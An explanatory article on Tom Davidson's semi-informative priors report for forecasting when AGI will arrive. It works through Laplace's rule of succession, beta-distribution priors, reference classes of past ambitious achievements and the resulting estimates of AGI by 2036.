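# Semi-informative priors and rule-of-succession models of when AGI will arrive

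## What the method asks and what evidence it allows

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the human's cost. Rule-of-succession models and their refinement, semi-informative priors, estimate when AGI will arrive from the size and length of the effort to build it, the fact that the effort has not yet succeeded, and how often researchers in other fields have reached comparably ambitious goals. Most other forecasts start from what current AI systems can do, how fast they improve, or how much computing power a human-level system might need. The fullest treatment of the method is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI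 by the end of 2036, with other plausible inputs giving 1% to 18%.

Davidson frames the question as a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which most people treat as the start of AI research. Once a year they receive a message giving the number of AI researchers, the amount of computation those researchers used, and whether anyone has built AGI. The answer is always no. In 2021, what probability should this person give to AGI being built by some later year?

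### Waiting for rain

As a smaller example, suppose a traveller lands in an unfamiliar country and wonders when it will rain. She thinks the country is equally likely to be wet, with rain on half of all days, or dry, with rain on one day in fifty. This belief, which she holds before seeing any evidence, is her *prior*. It implies a 26% chance of rain on her first day, the average of 50% and 2%.

Five days then pass without rain. The chance of this is about 3% in a wet country and about 90% in a dry one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, multiplies the weight on each possibility by the chance of what happened if that possibility were true, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. The traveller's weight on "wet" falls from 50% to about 3%. Under this revised belief, called her *posterior*, the chance of rain on the sixth day is 3.6%.

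That last figure is a *conditional probability*, the chance of rain on day six given that days one to five were dry. On arrival, she would have given only a 1.7% chance that the first rain would fall on day six, because it might well have come sooner. Davidson's 8% is likewise the chance of AGI by 2036 given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020. The "prior" in the report's title is therefore, strictly speaking, a posterior, since it already takes into account more than sixty years of failure, and it is a prior only in relation to all the evidence that Davidson leaves out.

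Each day in the example is a *trial* with a constant but unknown chance of success. Over the five dry days, the traveller's estimate of the climate changed while the climate stayed the same. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explainer from a research group that studies trends in AI, draws the same distinction for AGI. The model assumes a fixed chance of success per year, and each failure lowers the forecaster's estimate of that chance. A full treatment uses the same logic but spreads belief over every possible chance between 0 and 1 instead of just two.

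How much a dry spell should change the traveller's forecast depends on the chance of rain she started with. The notes to the edition on Open Philanthropy's old website give a separate rain example. Someone who gives rain a 1/2 chance on the first day expects a median wait of 1 day, and after ten dry days expects to wait 11 more. For someone who starts at 1/50, the same ten days raise the median wait from 49 days to 59, an increase of only about a fifth. Similarly, someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take centuries needs to revise that forecast only slightly after six decades without success.

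So the prior needs some support, and the traveller could find it in other countries she knows, perhaps those at the same latitude or those that grow the same crops. Such a set of comparable cases is a *reference class*. Forecasting from a reference class, rather than from the clouds and the barometer, is called taking the *outside view*, a term Davidson borrows from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and extends slightly. Latitude and crops may point to different climates, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which comparison is better. Davidson acknowledges the same problem with AGI and attributes the wide range of results to the subjectivity of the comparisons. A prior is "semi-informative" when common sense and reference classes have shaped it, whereas an "uninformative" prior is meant to express maximal uncertainty.

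### What the isolated forecaster may know

Davidson admits these kinds of evidence:

- AI has been a serious academic field since 1956, with AGI as an explicit aim.
- Science and engineering have produced many powerful technologies over the last few centuries, and the number of researchers has grown exponentially since about 1950.
- Most relevant experts regard AGI as feasible in principle. It is an ambitious goal, and reaching it would probably have a massive effect on society.
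- The inputs to AI research, past and projected: years of effort, number of researchers, and the amount of computation that goes into AI systems.
- A few intuitions about what a sensible forecast looks like. Success in the 501st year of effort, after 500 failures, should be less likely than success in the 51st year after 50. And from a position this ignorant, it would be odd to call AGI ten times likelier in the 2050s than in the 2060s.

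The method excludes all evidence about how AI works or what it can do. A forecaster may not even argue that AGI won't arrive in the next two years because the best systems are still some way short of it. Davidson also rules out estimates of how far researchers have come, as a fraction of the total distance, and of how much computation AGI would take. Comparisons between AI systems and the brain, arguments from physical limits or theorems of computer science, and AI researchers' opinions about dates are excluded too. Expert opinion on whether AGI is possible is allowed.

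The report does not always keep to these limits. In 1956 nobody could tell whether AI would become a lasting science or a passing fad within computer science. Davidson deals with this by letting the isolated person know in advance that AI would become a serious field and keep AGI as a central aim. This hindsight probably raises the forecast, because people cannot normally be sure that a new discipline with a grand ambition will become a serious field and keep that ambition.

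The method makes a larger exception for computation. Davidson's central estimate gives a quarter of the initial weight to versions of the model based on the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime of learning, or on the computation performed by all the brains of humanity's evolutionary ancestors. These are guesses at how much computation AGI might need, which are supposed to be excluded, so someone who had spent 1956 to 2021 in isolation with only the yearly messages to go on could not have arrived at the 8%.

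### Why leave out so much

Davidson justifies ignoring most of what people know about AI on the grounds that the resulting forecast provides a starting point. If the restricted evidence supports a probability of 5%, say, a reader can then ask whether the other evidence raises that figure, lowers it, or has no clear effect. That question is easier than "when will AGI arrive?", and it shows how much the forecast depends on the other evidence.

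There was also good reason to distrust the other evidence. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 dated predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another. Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, had similar doubts about surveys. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he argued that respondents were mostly answering off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts. Their dates might be too early, because people who engage with the question might be unusually enthusiastic about the technology, or too late, because they might be extrapolating from past progress without allowing for the rapid influx of researchers and money into the field. Karnofsky thought the errors in both directions were significant and put little weight on the results.

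Leaving evidence out makes sense only while that evidence is poor. Davidson gives the next iPhone as a counterexample, because nobody needs a prior over the release date once Apple has announced it. The method is also of little use where progress follows a steady, measurable trend, as the number of transistors on a chip long did, because one can extend the trend. It suits goals whose difficulty is deeply uncertain, which have no close precedents that all took about the same time, and which have no date by which success is nearly certain. Research at the edge of knowledge often fits that description. Davidson suggests that some political questions might too, such as when the United States will cease to be the strongest power.

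### From sunrises to AGI

The approach goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession treats each day as a trial and starts by assuming that every possible probability of sunrise is equally likely. According to Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Laplace took the Earth to be 5,000 years old, counted 1,826,213 sunrises, and calculated a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that the sun would fail to rise. He added that this figure applied only to someone who knew nothing else about sunrises, and that anyone who understood the mechanism should be far more confident that the sun would rise.

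Many critics overlooked that caveat and called the rule absurd. One objected that by the same reasoning a ten-year-old has an 11/12 chance of living another year and an eighty-year-old has an 81/82 chance. These results are ridiculous because the calculation ignores what everybody knows about ageing. With his isolation story, Davidson tries to meet Laplace's condition by describing a person for whom roughly this kind of calculation would be reasonable.

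By about 2012 people were applying the rule to AGI in online debate. In one exchange about a lone developer who had announced an AGI project, a commenter used Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of success, assuming about fifty earlier failures. Others replied that fifty was arbitrary, given how many research programmes, dissertations and hobby projects had attempted something similar, and that the rule's starting assumption of even odds was much too generous for claims of this sort. Nearly a decade later, Davidson also had to decide what to count as a trial and how likely success was before the first one.

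In a more careful version, *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) predicts when researchers will be able to see clearly how much work remains before AGI, rather than when AGI will arrive. *New Paper*, the announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes their analogy that instead of predicting take-off, "we predict when it will start taxiing to the runway." This avoids a problem with applying such models to large projects. Nobody expects a city on Mars next year, because the preparations would be visible long beforehand, but one can still be very uncertain about when the preparations will start.

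For this "time to taxi", Fallenstein and Mennen argued for a Pareto distribution, which gives substantial probability to the near future but also has a long tail of very late dates. They based one of their arguments on Laplace's rule, and Davidson notes that their curve is the continuous version of what the rule gives. On this curve, the likely remaining wait grows in proportion to the time already spent. After 57 years without success, from 1956 to 2013, there is an even chance of waiting at least another 57. They also argued against the familiar bell curve because its tail is so thin that, after centuries of failure, a forecaster would grow more certain each year that success was about to come. They concluded that a Pareto distribution justifies more attention to short-term strategies than a less skewed curve with the same median.

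The date in Davidson's headline comes from Karnofsky's 2016 essay, which gave a probability of at least 10% to "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky said he was fairly confident in the 10% and highly confident in a floor of 1%. These were inside-view figures, based on long discussions with a few AI researchers about recent progress and remaining obstacles. He acknowledged that most of those conversations were undocumented and that outsiders would find the claim hard to evaluate. Davidson chose 2036 so that readers could compare an outside-view number with Karnofsky's. The comparison is loose because AI could transform the economy or the pace of science without matching people at nearly everything. AGI by a given date should therefore be less likely than transformative AI by that date,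 so an 8% chance of AGI is compatible with a chance of 10% or more of transformative AI.

Open Philanthropy announced Davidson's report on March 25, 2021. Davidson published three academic reviews with it and responded to each. The computer scientist Joe Halpern wrote one, and the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser wrote another, in which they objected that research is not a series of identical trials. The third, Robin Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), is dated December 9, 2020, before the report came out. Tom Adamczewski checked the calculations and built an online tool that lets readers enter their own inputs. Davidson expected readers to reach different answers.

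## Laplace's rule and the general formula

### Deriving the rule

Laplace's rule gives the chance that the next trial succeeds when every earlier trial has failed and nobody knew at the outset how likely success was. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains it with billiard balls. Someone rolls a ball along a table and marks where it stops. The mark's distance from the left edge, as a fraction of the table's length, represents the unknown chance of success, p. The ball is equally likely to stop anywhere along the table, so p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, which is called a *uniform* prior. The person then rolls more balls, counting each one that stops to the left of the mark as a success and each one that stops to the right as a failure.

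Suppose n balls have all stopped to the right of the first ball, so that n + 1 balls are on the table. The next ball can stop leftmost, rightmost or between any two neighbours, which gives n + 2 possible places. Every order of randomly rolled balls is equally likely, so each place has the same chance. Only the leftmost place is to the left of the first ball, so the chance of success is 1/(n + 2).

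Algebra gives the same answer. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The average of this over all values of p from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1), and the average for n + 1 failures is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance of another failure after the first n. The chance of success is therefore 1/(n + 2).

Laplace's rule in effect adds two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure. Davidson calls these virtual observations and credits the idea to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Without them, the estimate would be the fraction of past trials that succeeded, 0 out of n, which would make success impossible after a single failure.

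### The 20% forecast

For AGI, let each calendar year of research be a trial. Between 1956 and 2020 the field went through 64 of them without success, so the rule gives 2021 a chance of 1/66. If 2021 also fails, the chance for 2022 drops to 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years to the end of 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × 67/68 × … × 80/81.

Each denominator cancels against the next numerator, leaving 65/81 as the chance of no AGI by the end of 2036. The chance of AGI by then is therefore 16/81, or about 20%. (The product Davidson prints has one factor too many, which would give 21%.) The same cancellation shows that after n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1). For the century to 2120, this gives 61%.

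### Two faults

Davidson rejects the 20% because the same calculation would have given implausibly high probabilities in 1956. With no failures yet on record, the rule gives a 1/2 chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 10/11 chance, or 91%, within ten years. Anyone in 1956 could have known that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Sixty-four years of failure have since reduced the effect of this initial optimism, but the 20% for 2036 is still higher than it would be with a lower starting probability.

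The other fault is that the result depends on the length chosen for a trial, even though that choice changes nothing about AI. Ten years contain five two-year trials, which makes the chance of success within the first decade 5/6, or 83%. Monthly trials make it 120/121, or 99%, and daily trials make it more than 99.9%. The rule gives the first trial even odds of success however long it lasts, so the median wait at the outset is one day for a forecaster who counts in days and thirty years for one who counts in thirty-year blocks.

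A uniform prior is neutral only about the quantity it is placed on. Someone who treats all monthly chances of success as equally likely also assumes that a year of research succeeds with probability 12/13. A comment on *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the similar point that the uniform prior is the most uncertain one if chances are measured as probabilities, but not if they are measured as odds or log odds.

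Statisticians have other "uninformative" priors. The Jeffreys prior gives the same results on all of those scales. It puts more weight on values of p close to 0 and 1, on the assumption that many events are almost sure either to happen or not to. Arbital suggests that even Laplace, who knew no solar physics, should perhaps have treated "always rises" and "never rises" as especially likely. The Haldane prior puts all the weight on the two extremes, and after one failure it gives the crude forecaster's answer, a chance of zero.

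Both priors keep these faults. They treat success and failure symmetrically, so they still give AGI a 50% chance in the first year. The Jeffreys prior gives 82% for the first ten years, or about 95% if each trial is a month instead of a year.

### The general rule

All three priors belong to one family, the *beta distributions*. A beta distribution is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose height at p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). One can think of a and b as the numbers of virtual successes and failures. The distribution's average is a/(a + b). The uniform prior has a = b = 1, the Jeffreys prior has a = b = 1/2, and the Haldane prior is the limit as a and b both shrink to zero.

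The family is convenient because it is easy to update. By Bayes' rule, a failed trial multiplies the curve by 1 − p, which adds 1 to b and leaves a unchanged. After n failures the average is a/(a + b + n), which is the chance that the next trial succeeds.

Davidson describes the same curves with two other numbers. One is the first-trial probability, 1/N, which equals a/(a + b). The other is the number of virtual successes, v, which is simply a. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by v gives the general rule:

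chance of success on the next trial, after n failures = 1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, v = 1. The denominator, N + n/v, combines two reasons for doubt. N reflects how hard the goal looked before anyone tried, and n/v reflects the doubt added by failures. N is the larger term at first, but n/v exceeds it after enough failures.

Fixing the total number of virtual observations, successes and failures together, makes pessimistic forecasters update too much on failures they expected. If the total is 20, then 20 observed failures halve any starting probability. A forecaster who starts at 1/2 falls to 1/4, and one who starts at 1/500 falls to 1/1,000, even though someone that pessimistic would expect 20 failures. If the number of virtual successes, v, is fixed at 1 instead, the second forecaster moves only from 1/500 to 1/520.

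For several trials in a row, v = 1 again gives a product that cancels. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(N + n + m − 1).

Davidson's central value for N is 300, based on the track record of other ambitious research goals. With n = 64 and m = 16, the formula gives 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or 4.2%. This is lower than the headline 8% because the 8% also draws on versions that count researchers and computation, which have both been growing fast.

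| Prior | First-trial probability | v | AGI within the first ten years | AGI in 2021, after 64 failures | AGI by end of 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1/2 | 1 | 91% | 1/66 | 20% |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 0.5 | 82% | 1/130 | 11% |
| Haldane | 1/2 | 0 (limit) | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Davidson's central values | 1/300 | 1 | 3.2% | 1/364 | 4.2% |

As in the rain example, failure reduces the lower starting probability much less. After 64 years of failure, Laplace's annual chance falls from 1/2 to 1/66, while Davidson's falls only from 1/300 to 1/364. Starting at 1/300 is mathematically the same as starting with Laplace's rule and adding 298 years of failure before the Dartmouth workshop.

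A low starting probability also makes the forecast less sensitive to the other choices. Under Laplace's rule, moving the start date from 1800 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7% to 43%. With N = 300, the same move raises it from 3% to 5%.

When v = 1 and there have been no failures yet, setting the formula's chance of success to one half gives a median wait of m = N − 1. For someone who began with N = 300 in 1956, the median wait was 299 years, and after 64 failures it is a further 363 years. This helps in choosing N, because people can judge how long a project might take more easily than how likely it is to succeed in its first year.

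For other values of v the product does not cancel so neatly. A good approximation to the chance of success in the next m trials is

1 − ((vN + n)/(vN + n + m))^v.

With N = 300 and v = 0.5, this gives 3.5% for AGI by 2036, and multiplying out all sixteen factors gives 3.6%. A smaller v lowers the forecast because each failure counts for more. A reasonable value of v depends on how fast a sensible person would lose confidence as failures accumulate.

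Under the general rule, the forecast does not depend on the unit of time if N is chosen to match the unit. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first twenty years of research. With v = 1, this requires N = 181 for yearly trials and N = 2,161 for monthly trials. The forecast for 2036 is 6.2% either way. The median wait is also the same, at 180 years or 2,160 months, whereas Laplace's rule fixes the median at one unit, however long the unit is.

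Davidson acknowledges that the mathematics predates his work. Several statisticians and philosophers had already proposed beta distributions as a generalisation of Laplace's rule, and with v = 1 the framework is equivalent to one of Carnap's systems of inductive logic. But Davidson found none who treated the start date and the definition of a trial as choices that a forecaster has to make and defend.

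Like Laplace's rule, the general rule treats eventual success as certain if the trials go on for ever, because the chance of failing in all of the next m trials shrinks towards zero as m grows. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss this as the confirmation problem. However many sunrises Laplace counted, his rule gave zero probability to the sun rising on every future day. A forecaster who thinks AGI may be impossible therefore has to set aside some probability for that separately.

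### In defence of the simple rule

A commenter on Davidson's Effective Altruism Forum post, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, was still tempted to use Laplace's rule, and pointed out that the unit of time hardly matters once enough time has passed. Assuming AGI does not arrive before 2028, the rule gives about 10% for AGI by 2036 whether one counts in years or in days. This is because the 1 in the formula m/(n + m + 1) stands for a single unit, and next to eighty years it makes little difference whether that unit is a year or a day.

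Davidson agreed, but noted that the choice of time unit stops mattering only once the rule implies that AGI should almost certainly have arrived already. Laplace's rule gave a 64 in 65 chance that AGI would arrive by 2020. The agreement between years and days is therefore little reassurance about the rule, since it depends on AGI not having arrived by then, which the rule had made very improbable.

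The commenter also observed that 10% is close to Davidson's 8%, but the two figures rest on different assumptions. For the 8%, Davidson assumed only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. Under the commenter's assumption, Davidson's estimate falls to about 4%.

The commenter also said that the participants at Dartmouth were "gloriously optimistic", so perhaps a starting probability of 50% was not such a strange belief for 1956. Davidson took this as some reason for a higher starting value, but not one as high as 50%. Even in a list of unusually quick and dramatic advances, milestones took over fifty years on average to reach, and the list left out the projects that failed.

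The commenter also worried about double counting. People call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because 65 years of work have not produced it, so a forecaster who lowers the starting probability for that reason and then updates on the 65 years uses the same evidence twice. Davidson replied that the label would have been fair in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all labour. But he conceded that knowing the outcome might have influenced the choice of range, in which case the range is too low. This is the commenter's best point, because anyone who picks N today knows how the last decades went, and the formula cannot correct for that knowledge.

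Still, the absence of AGI by 2020 is strong evidence against Laplace's rule itself. Under the rule, the chance of reaching 2020 without AGI was 1/65, compared with 82% under the version with N = 300. A forecaster who gave both equal weight in 1956 would have given Laplace's rule less than 2% of the weight by 2020.

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) aim to remove the rule's dependence on how time is divided into trials. They imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. The other counts ten yearly trials and finds a chance of 11/21, or 52%. Dividing the decade into more trials brings the answer closer to one half.

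The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule drops trials and assumes that events arrive at some constant average rate per unit of time. The prior over this rate must stay the same when one switches from years to months, so its density must be proportional to 1 divided by the rate. The total weight of this prior is infinite, but once at least one event has occurred, Bayes' rule turns it into usable probabilities. After S events in a period of length T, the chance of none in a further period t is (1 + t/T)^(−S).

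When no events have occurred, as with AGI, this formula fails because it implies that none ever will. Sevilla and Erdil fix this by adding one virtual success, so that the chance of no event becomes 1/(1 + t/T). They derive this result both by applying Laplace's rule to ever shorter trials and by using a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that gives more weight to simpler computer programs.

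For AGI, T is 64 and t is 16, so the chance of success by 2036 is 1 − 1/1.25, or exactly 20%. The time-invariant rule removes the dependence on units but is still optimistic. After a single year of failed research, it would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within the next ten. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the rule does badly when the period observed is short and there was reason to expect a long wait. They call Davidson's approach a solid choice where comparable cases are available, although they would like a more rigorous argument for the value of v. They say their own rule is quick to apply because it requires no judgement about N or v.

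With v = 1, the two approaches differ only in M, the median wait that a forecaster expected at the outset. After T years of failure, the chance of success in the next t years under the general rule is t/(M + T + t). Setting M to zero gives the time-invariant rule, and setting it to 299 years gives Davidson's 4.2%.

### "It has lasted Y years, so expect Y more"

People often apply Laplace's rule without knowing it when they reason that something that has lasted Y years will probably last about another Y. Davidson's counterexample is a new building that has stood for a month. By this reasoning it should stand for about another month, which is absurd because most buildings stand for decades. As with the 50% for 1956, the error comes when people assume that the thing was as likely as not to end almost as soon as it began.

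*Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, an entry in Issa Rice's personal wiki, Issawiki, offers a partial defence. Rice agrees that a forecast about a building should draw on all the other buildings one knows of, but argues that the month-for-a-month guess would be "wrong but still reasonable" for someone who had never seen a building, because any other method would also get it wrong with so little information.

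This is fair to Laplace, who attached much the same condition to his own rule, but it does not justify the 20% estimate. Davidson's isolated forecaster knows how long other sciences took to reach their major goals. Those cases may not resemble AGI closely, but even a loose resemblance is enough to rule out a 50% chance of AGI in the first year.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott turned the same reasoning into a general principle. According to *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the idea came to him as he contemplated the Berlin Wall. If there is nothing special about the moment at which we encounter something, it is as likely to be in the first half of its life as in the second, so there is an even chance that it will last at least as long again. Ord (2023) reports in *The Lindy Effect* that Gott applied this principle with considerable success to the runs of Broadway plays and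 the reigns of world leaders. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* accepts that the principle contains a little truth but rejects Gott's claim that it applies universally.

The formula with M shows the limits of the principle. With v = 1, the median remaining wait after Y years is M + Y. If M is fifty years for a typical building, a building that has stood for a month has a median remaining life of fifty years and a month. "Another Y years" is close to right only when Y is much larger than M, that is, when the thing has already lasted far longer than expected.

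The principle also depends on what "expect" means. Ord shows that in Laplace's model the median remaining wait is about as long as the time already elapsed, but the average wait is infinite, because very long waits are likely enough to push the average up without limit. So "on average, another Y years" is false even where the principle works best. The wait also depends on v, the number of virtual successes. Davidson notes that setting v to 0.5 would turn "another Y" into "another 2Y". That figure is the reciprocal of the chance per year, and the median by Ord's formula is longer, at 3Y.

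Ord identifies two situations in which the pattern fails however long one waits. It disappears if the chance of ending grows exponentially with age, as it does for people in later life. It also fades if one is sure that the chance per year is above some fixed minimum, because further survival eventually provides little new information. A forecaster who was certain that every year of AI research had at least a 1% chance of producing AGI could not keep lengthening the expected wait indefinitely.

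For AGI, another commenter on Davidson's forum post objected from the opposite direction, arguing that the people who ask when it will arrive are not spread evenly over the field's history. If their number grows exponentially, most of them ask shortly before AGI arrives, and a typical asker is only about one doubling away from it. This argument requires each asker to treat themselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever ask, an assumption at least as contentious as Gott's about moments in time.

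A median wait as long again as the 64 years of failure up to the end of 2020 would put the median date for AGI in the mid-2080s. With N = 300, the median wait is 363 years, which puts the date in the 2380s. Sixty-four years of failure are too little evidence to choose between these dates, so almost all of the difference comes from the starting probability.

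## Setting the starting probability from past ambitious goals

Nobody can observe how likely AGI was in the first year of AI research, so Davidson infers the figure from other goals. He first lists several reference classes that each share some feature with AGI, such as how ambitious the goal is or how much it is likely to affect society. For each class, he estimates the chance of success within some period and converts it into a first-trial probability. He then weighs the results by how relevant each class seems.

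The conversion turns the earlier formula around. With one virtual success and no failures yet, the chance of success within the first m years is m/(N + m − 1). If a reference class suggests that this chance should be q, then

N = 1 + m × (1 − q)/q.

Davidson demonstrates the procedure with invented numbers. Suppose researchers solve 25% of hard computer science problems within twenty years. Then N = 1 + 20 × 0.75/0.25 = 61, so the starting probability from this class is about 1/60. Suppose also that technologies able to automate a wide range of tasks appear less than once a century, which puts AGI's annual chance below 1/100. If academic fields have at least a 5% chance of reaching an ambitious goal within fifty years, the first-trial probability is at least 1/951. Someone who sees AGI as many computer science problems rather than one might give the 1/60 little weight and settle on a range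 of 1/1,000 to 1/100.

Davidson gets the same range from real cases. That may be a coincidence, but the procedure leaves room to reach a figure one already finds sensible. He openly says that he put most of his effort into the framework, considers all his arguments for particular values fairly weak, and chose his four reference classes because he could get numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant. He hopes that several weak arguments together will narrow the range more than any one alone.

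### Eleven achievements

Davidson finds the most informative class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that an established field of science or engineering is explicitly trying to build. In a supplement to the report, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, he argues that AGI belongs in this class. AI researchers have aimed at AGI since Dartmouth, and about forty organisations were working on it when he wrote, including the well-funded laboratory DeepMind. The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, although perhaps only in biological form.

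A technology counts as feasible only if a large proportion of experts expect it to be possible eventually and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within a number of decades. The second condition uses expert opinion about dates, which the method is supposed to exclude.

Ideally, Davidson would have collected data on how often such fields succeed. Instead, he offers a list of successes as an "intuition pump" and does not claim that it is complete.

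| Field | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 1895, before the discovery of the electron | 1970, the standard model of particle physics | 75 |
| Nuclear physics | 1930, before anyone knew of the strong nuclear force | 1945, the atom bomb | 15 |
| Chemistry | 1789, Lavoisier's definition of an element | 1871, Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
| Genetics | 1927, before anyone knew that DNA carries genetic information | 1957, an account of how DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 30 |
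| Genetic engineering | 1927, as above | 2020, rapid sequencing, synthesis and editing of DNA | 93 |
| Medicine | 1900, infections treated mostly with folk remedies | 1962, most of today's classes of antibiotics on the market | 62 |
| Flight | 1900, before the first controlled powered flight | 1969, the moon landing and the jumbo jet | 69 |
| Computing | 1945, the first general-purpose digital computer | 2015, more than 3 billion internet users | 70 |
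| Solar power | 1881, the first solar panel | 2017, 2.6% of the world's electricity | 136 |
| Electrification | 1880, its beginnings in the US and Britain | 1960, its completion there | 80 |
| Steam | 1712, the first commercial steam engine | 1860, 80% of power in the US | 148 |

Davidson reports 11 examples, with a median of 75 years and a mean of 78. His list has only ten entries, but all three figures are correct if the DNA entry counts as two achievements and the nuclear entry ends with the bomb instead of the first nuclear power plant in 1951.

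Few of these periods measure how long a field took to reach a goal it had set itself. No physicist in 1895 was trying to complete the standard model, since most of its particles and forces were still unknown, and the people building gliders in 1900 were not trying to reach the moon. Davidson chose the end points knowing what each field had gone on to achieve, and other end points would have been just as defensible. If the goal for flight had been a working aeroplane, the entry would be 3 years instead of 69, because the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

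Another problem is that the periods for steam, solar power, electrification and computing cover the spread of technologies that already existed, so the matching period for AGI would begin with the first AGI system rather than the Dartmouth workshop. Leaving these four out lowers the mean from 78 years to 61, but the median only from 75 to 69.

There is also a case for keeping them. AGI as Davidson defines it has to match people on cost as well as ability, and early versions of a technology, such as the highly inefficient solar panel of 1881, seldom meet a standard like that. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, likewise concludes from the history of steam, electricity and information technology that AI's full economic effect will take time. A laboratory demonstration of something like AGI might precede AGI in Davidson's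 sense by many years.

### Three ways to read the list

Taken at face value, the list suggests that AGI would need about as long as the other achievements. With one virtual success, a starting probability of 1/N gives a median wait of N − 1 years, so a median of 75 years corresponds to 1/76. In the supplement, Davidson says this naive reading supports a range of 1/100 to 1/50. He then derives three figures, each from a judgement about what would be reasonable to believe at the outset.

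Davidson's lowest estimate is a lower bound. Given what other fields achieved in a few decades, he thinks it would be overconfident to give AI research less than a 3% chance of success within a century of sustained effort, or less than 1% within thirty years. Under the formula, the 3% corresponds to N = 1 + 100 × 0.97/0.03 = 3,234 and the 1% to N = 1 + 30 × 0.99/0.01 = 2,971. Davidson rounds both to a starting probability of 1/3,000, but adds that the true lower bound is probably 1/1,000, which would mean a 9% chance within a century.

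The optimistic figure assumes that AGI resembles the quicker achievements on the list. A 50% chance of success within fifty years gives N = 51, or a starting probability of about 1/50.

For the conservative figure he assumes a 25% chance within a century, which gives N = 1 + 100 × 0.75/0.25 = 301 and a starting probability of about 1/300. He goes below the naive reading for several reasons. AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list. It may also take the form of thousands of specialised systems, as the researcher Eric Drexler has described. Extending such a collection to every human task could require many separate breakthroughs and take more than a century. Researchers may also do better exploring a new area freely than pursuing a goal announced in advance, in which case AI research might well produce something transformative that isn't AGI.

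The most serious reason is selection bias. Davidson listed these achievements because they had succeeded and left out the many research programmes that failed. In 1956 nobody could tell whether AI would succeed or fail. Davidson divides the first-trial probability by 3 to correct for this bias.

He thinks the bias is somewhat smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The model counts only years of sustained effort by a serious field, and researchers would probably have abandoned a hopeless project before long. Most experts also consider AGI feasible, which was not true of every failed programme. The first reason is weaker, because a forecaster in 1956 could not have known that the effort would last, and people tried for many centuries to turn lead into gold.

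The factor of 3 is a guess, and the right correction depends on how many failed programmes the list leaves out. Nine of the eleven periods are shorter than a century, a success rate of 82%. Lowering that to 25% would require adding about 25 similarly serious programmes that went a century without reaching their goals. Adding only five would lower it to 56%, while adding 250 would lower it to 3%, the level of Davidson's floor. The number of such failures depends largely on how serious an effort must be to qualify, and Davidson did not try to count them.

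The formula allows somewhat for failure even before Davidson applies the factor of 3. With one virtual success and a median wait of 75 years, it gives a one in four chance of waiting more than 225 years, although the longest period on the list is 148 years. A forecaster who thinks this long tail already accounts for the missing failures would want a smaller correction than his.

### Technologies that transformed society

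AGI's effects would be so extreme that many people doubt it is coming. Davidson quantifies this doubt using a second reference class, technological developments that transformed work and society. If such developments are rare, the annual chance of AGI must be low, since AGI is only one form they could take. The class therefore gives an upper limit on that chance rather than an estimate of it.

Davidson assumes that two transformative developments have occurred. The obvious candidates are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which Karnofsky used to define transformative AI. If every year were equally likely to bring such a change, two in roughly ten thousand years would give an annual chance of about 1/5,000. But far more technological change happens in a modern year than in a Bronze Age year. Davidson therefore assumes that the chance of a transformation in any year is proportional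 to that year's technological progress, and he reaches a limit of 1/130. In the simplest version of this calculation, the annual chance is twice the year's share of all progress so far, so 1/130 would describe a year that contained 1/260 of the total.

Anyone who accepts 1/130 as the upper limit on the first-trial probability should put the chance of AGI by 2036 at no more than 7.7%, if trials are calendar years. The limit depends on what one counts as a transformation. Kishtainy treats steam, electricity and information technology as earlier general-purpose technologies, which have many uses and raise productivity throughout the economy. That makes three since the late eighteenth century, or about one every eighty years. A limit of 1/80 would allow a forecast of 10% by 2036.

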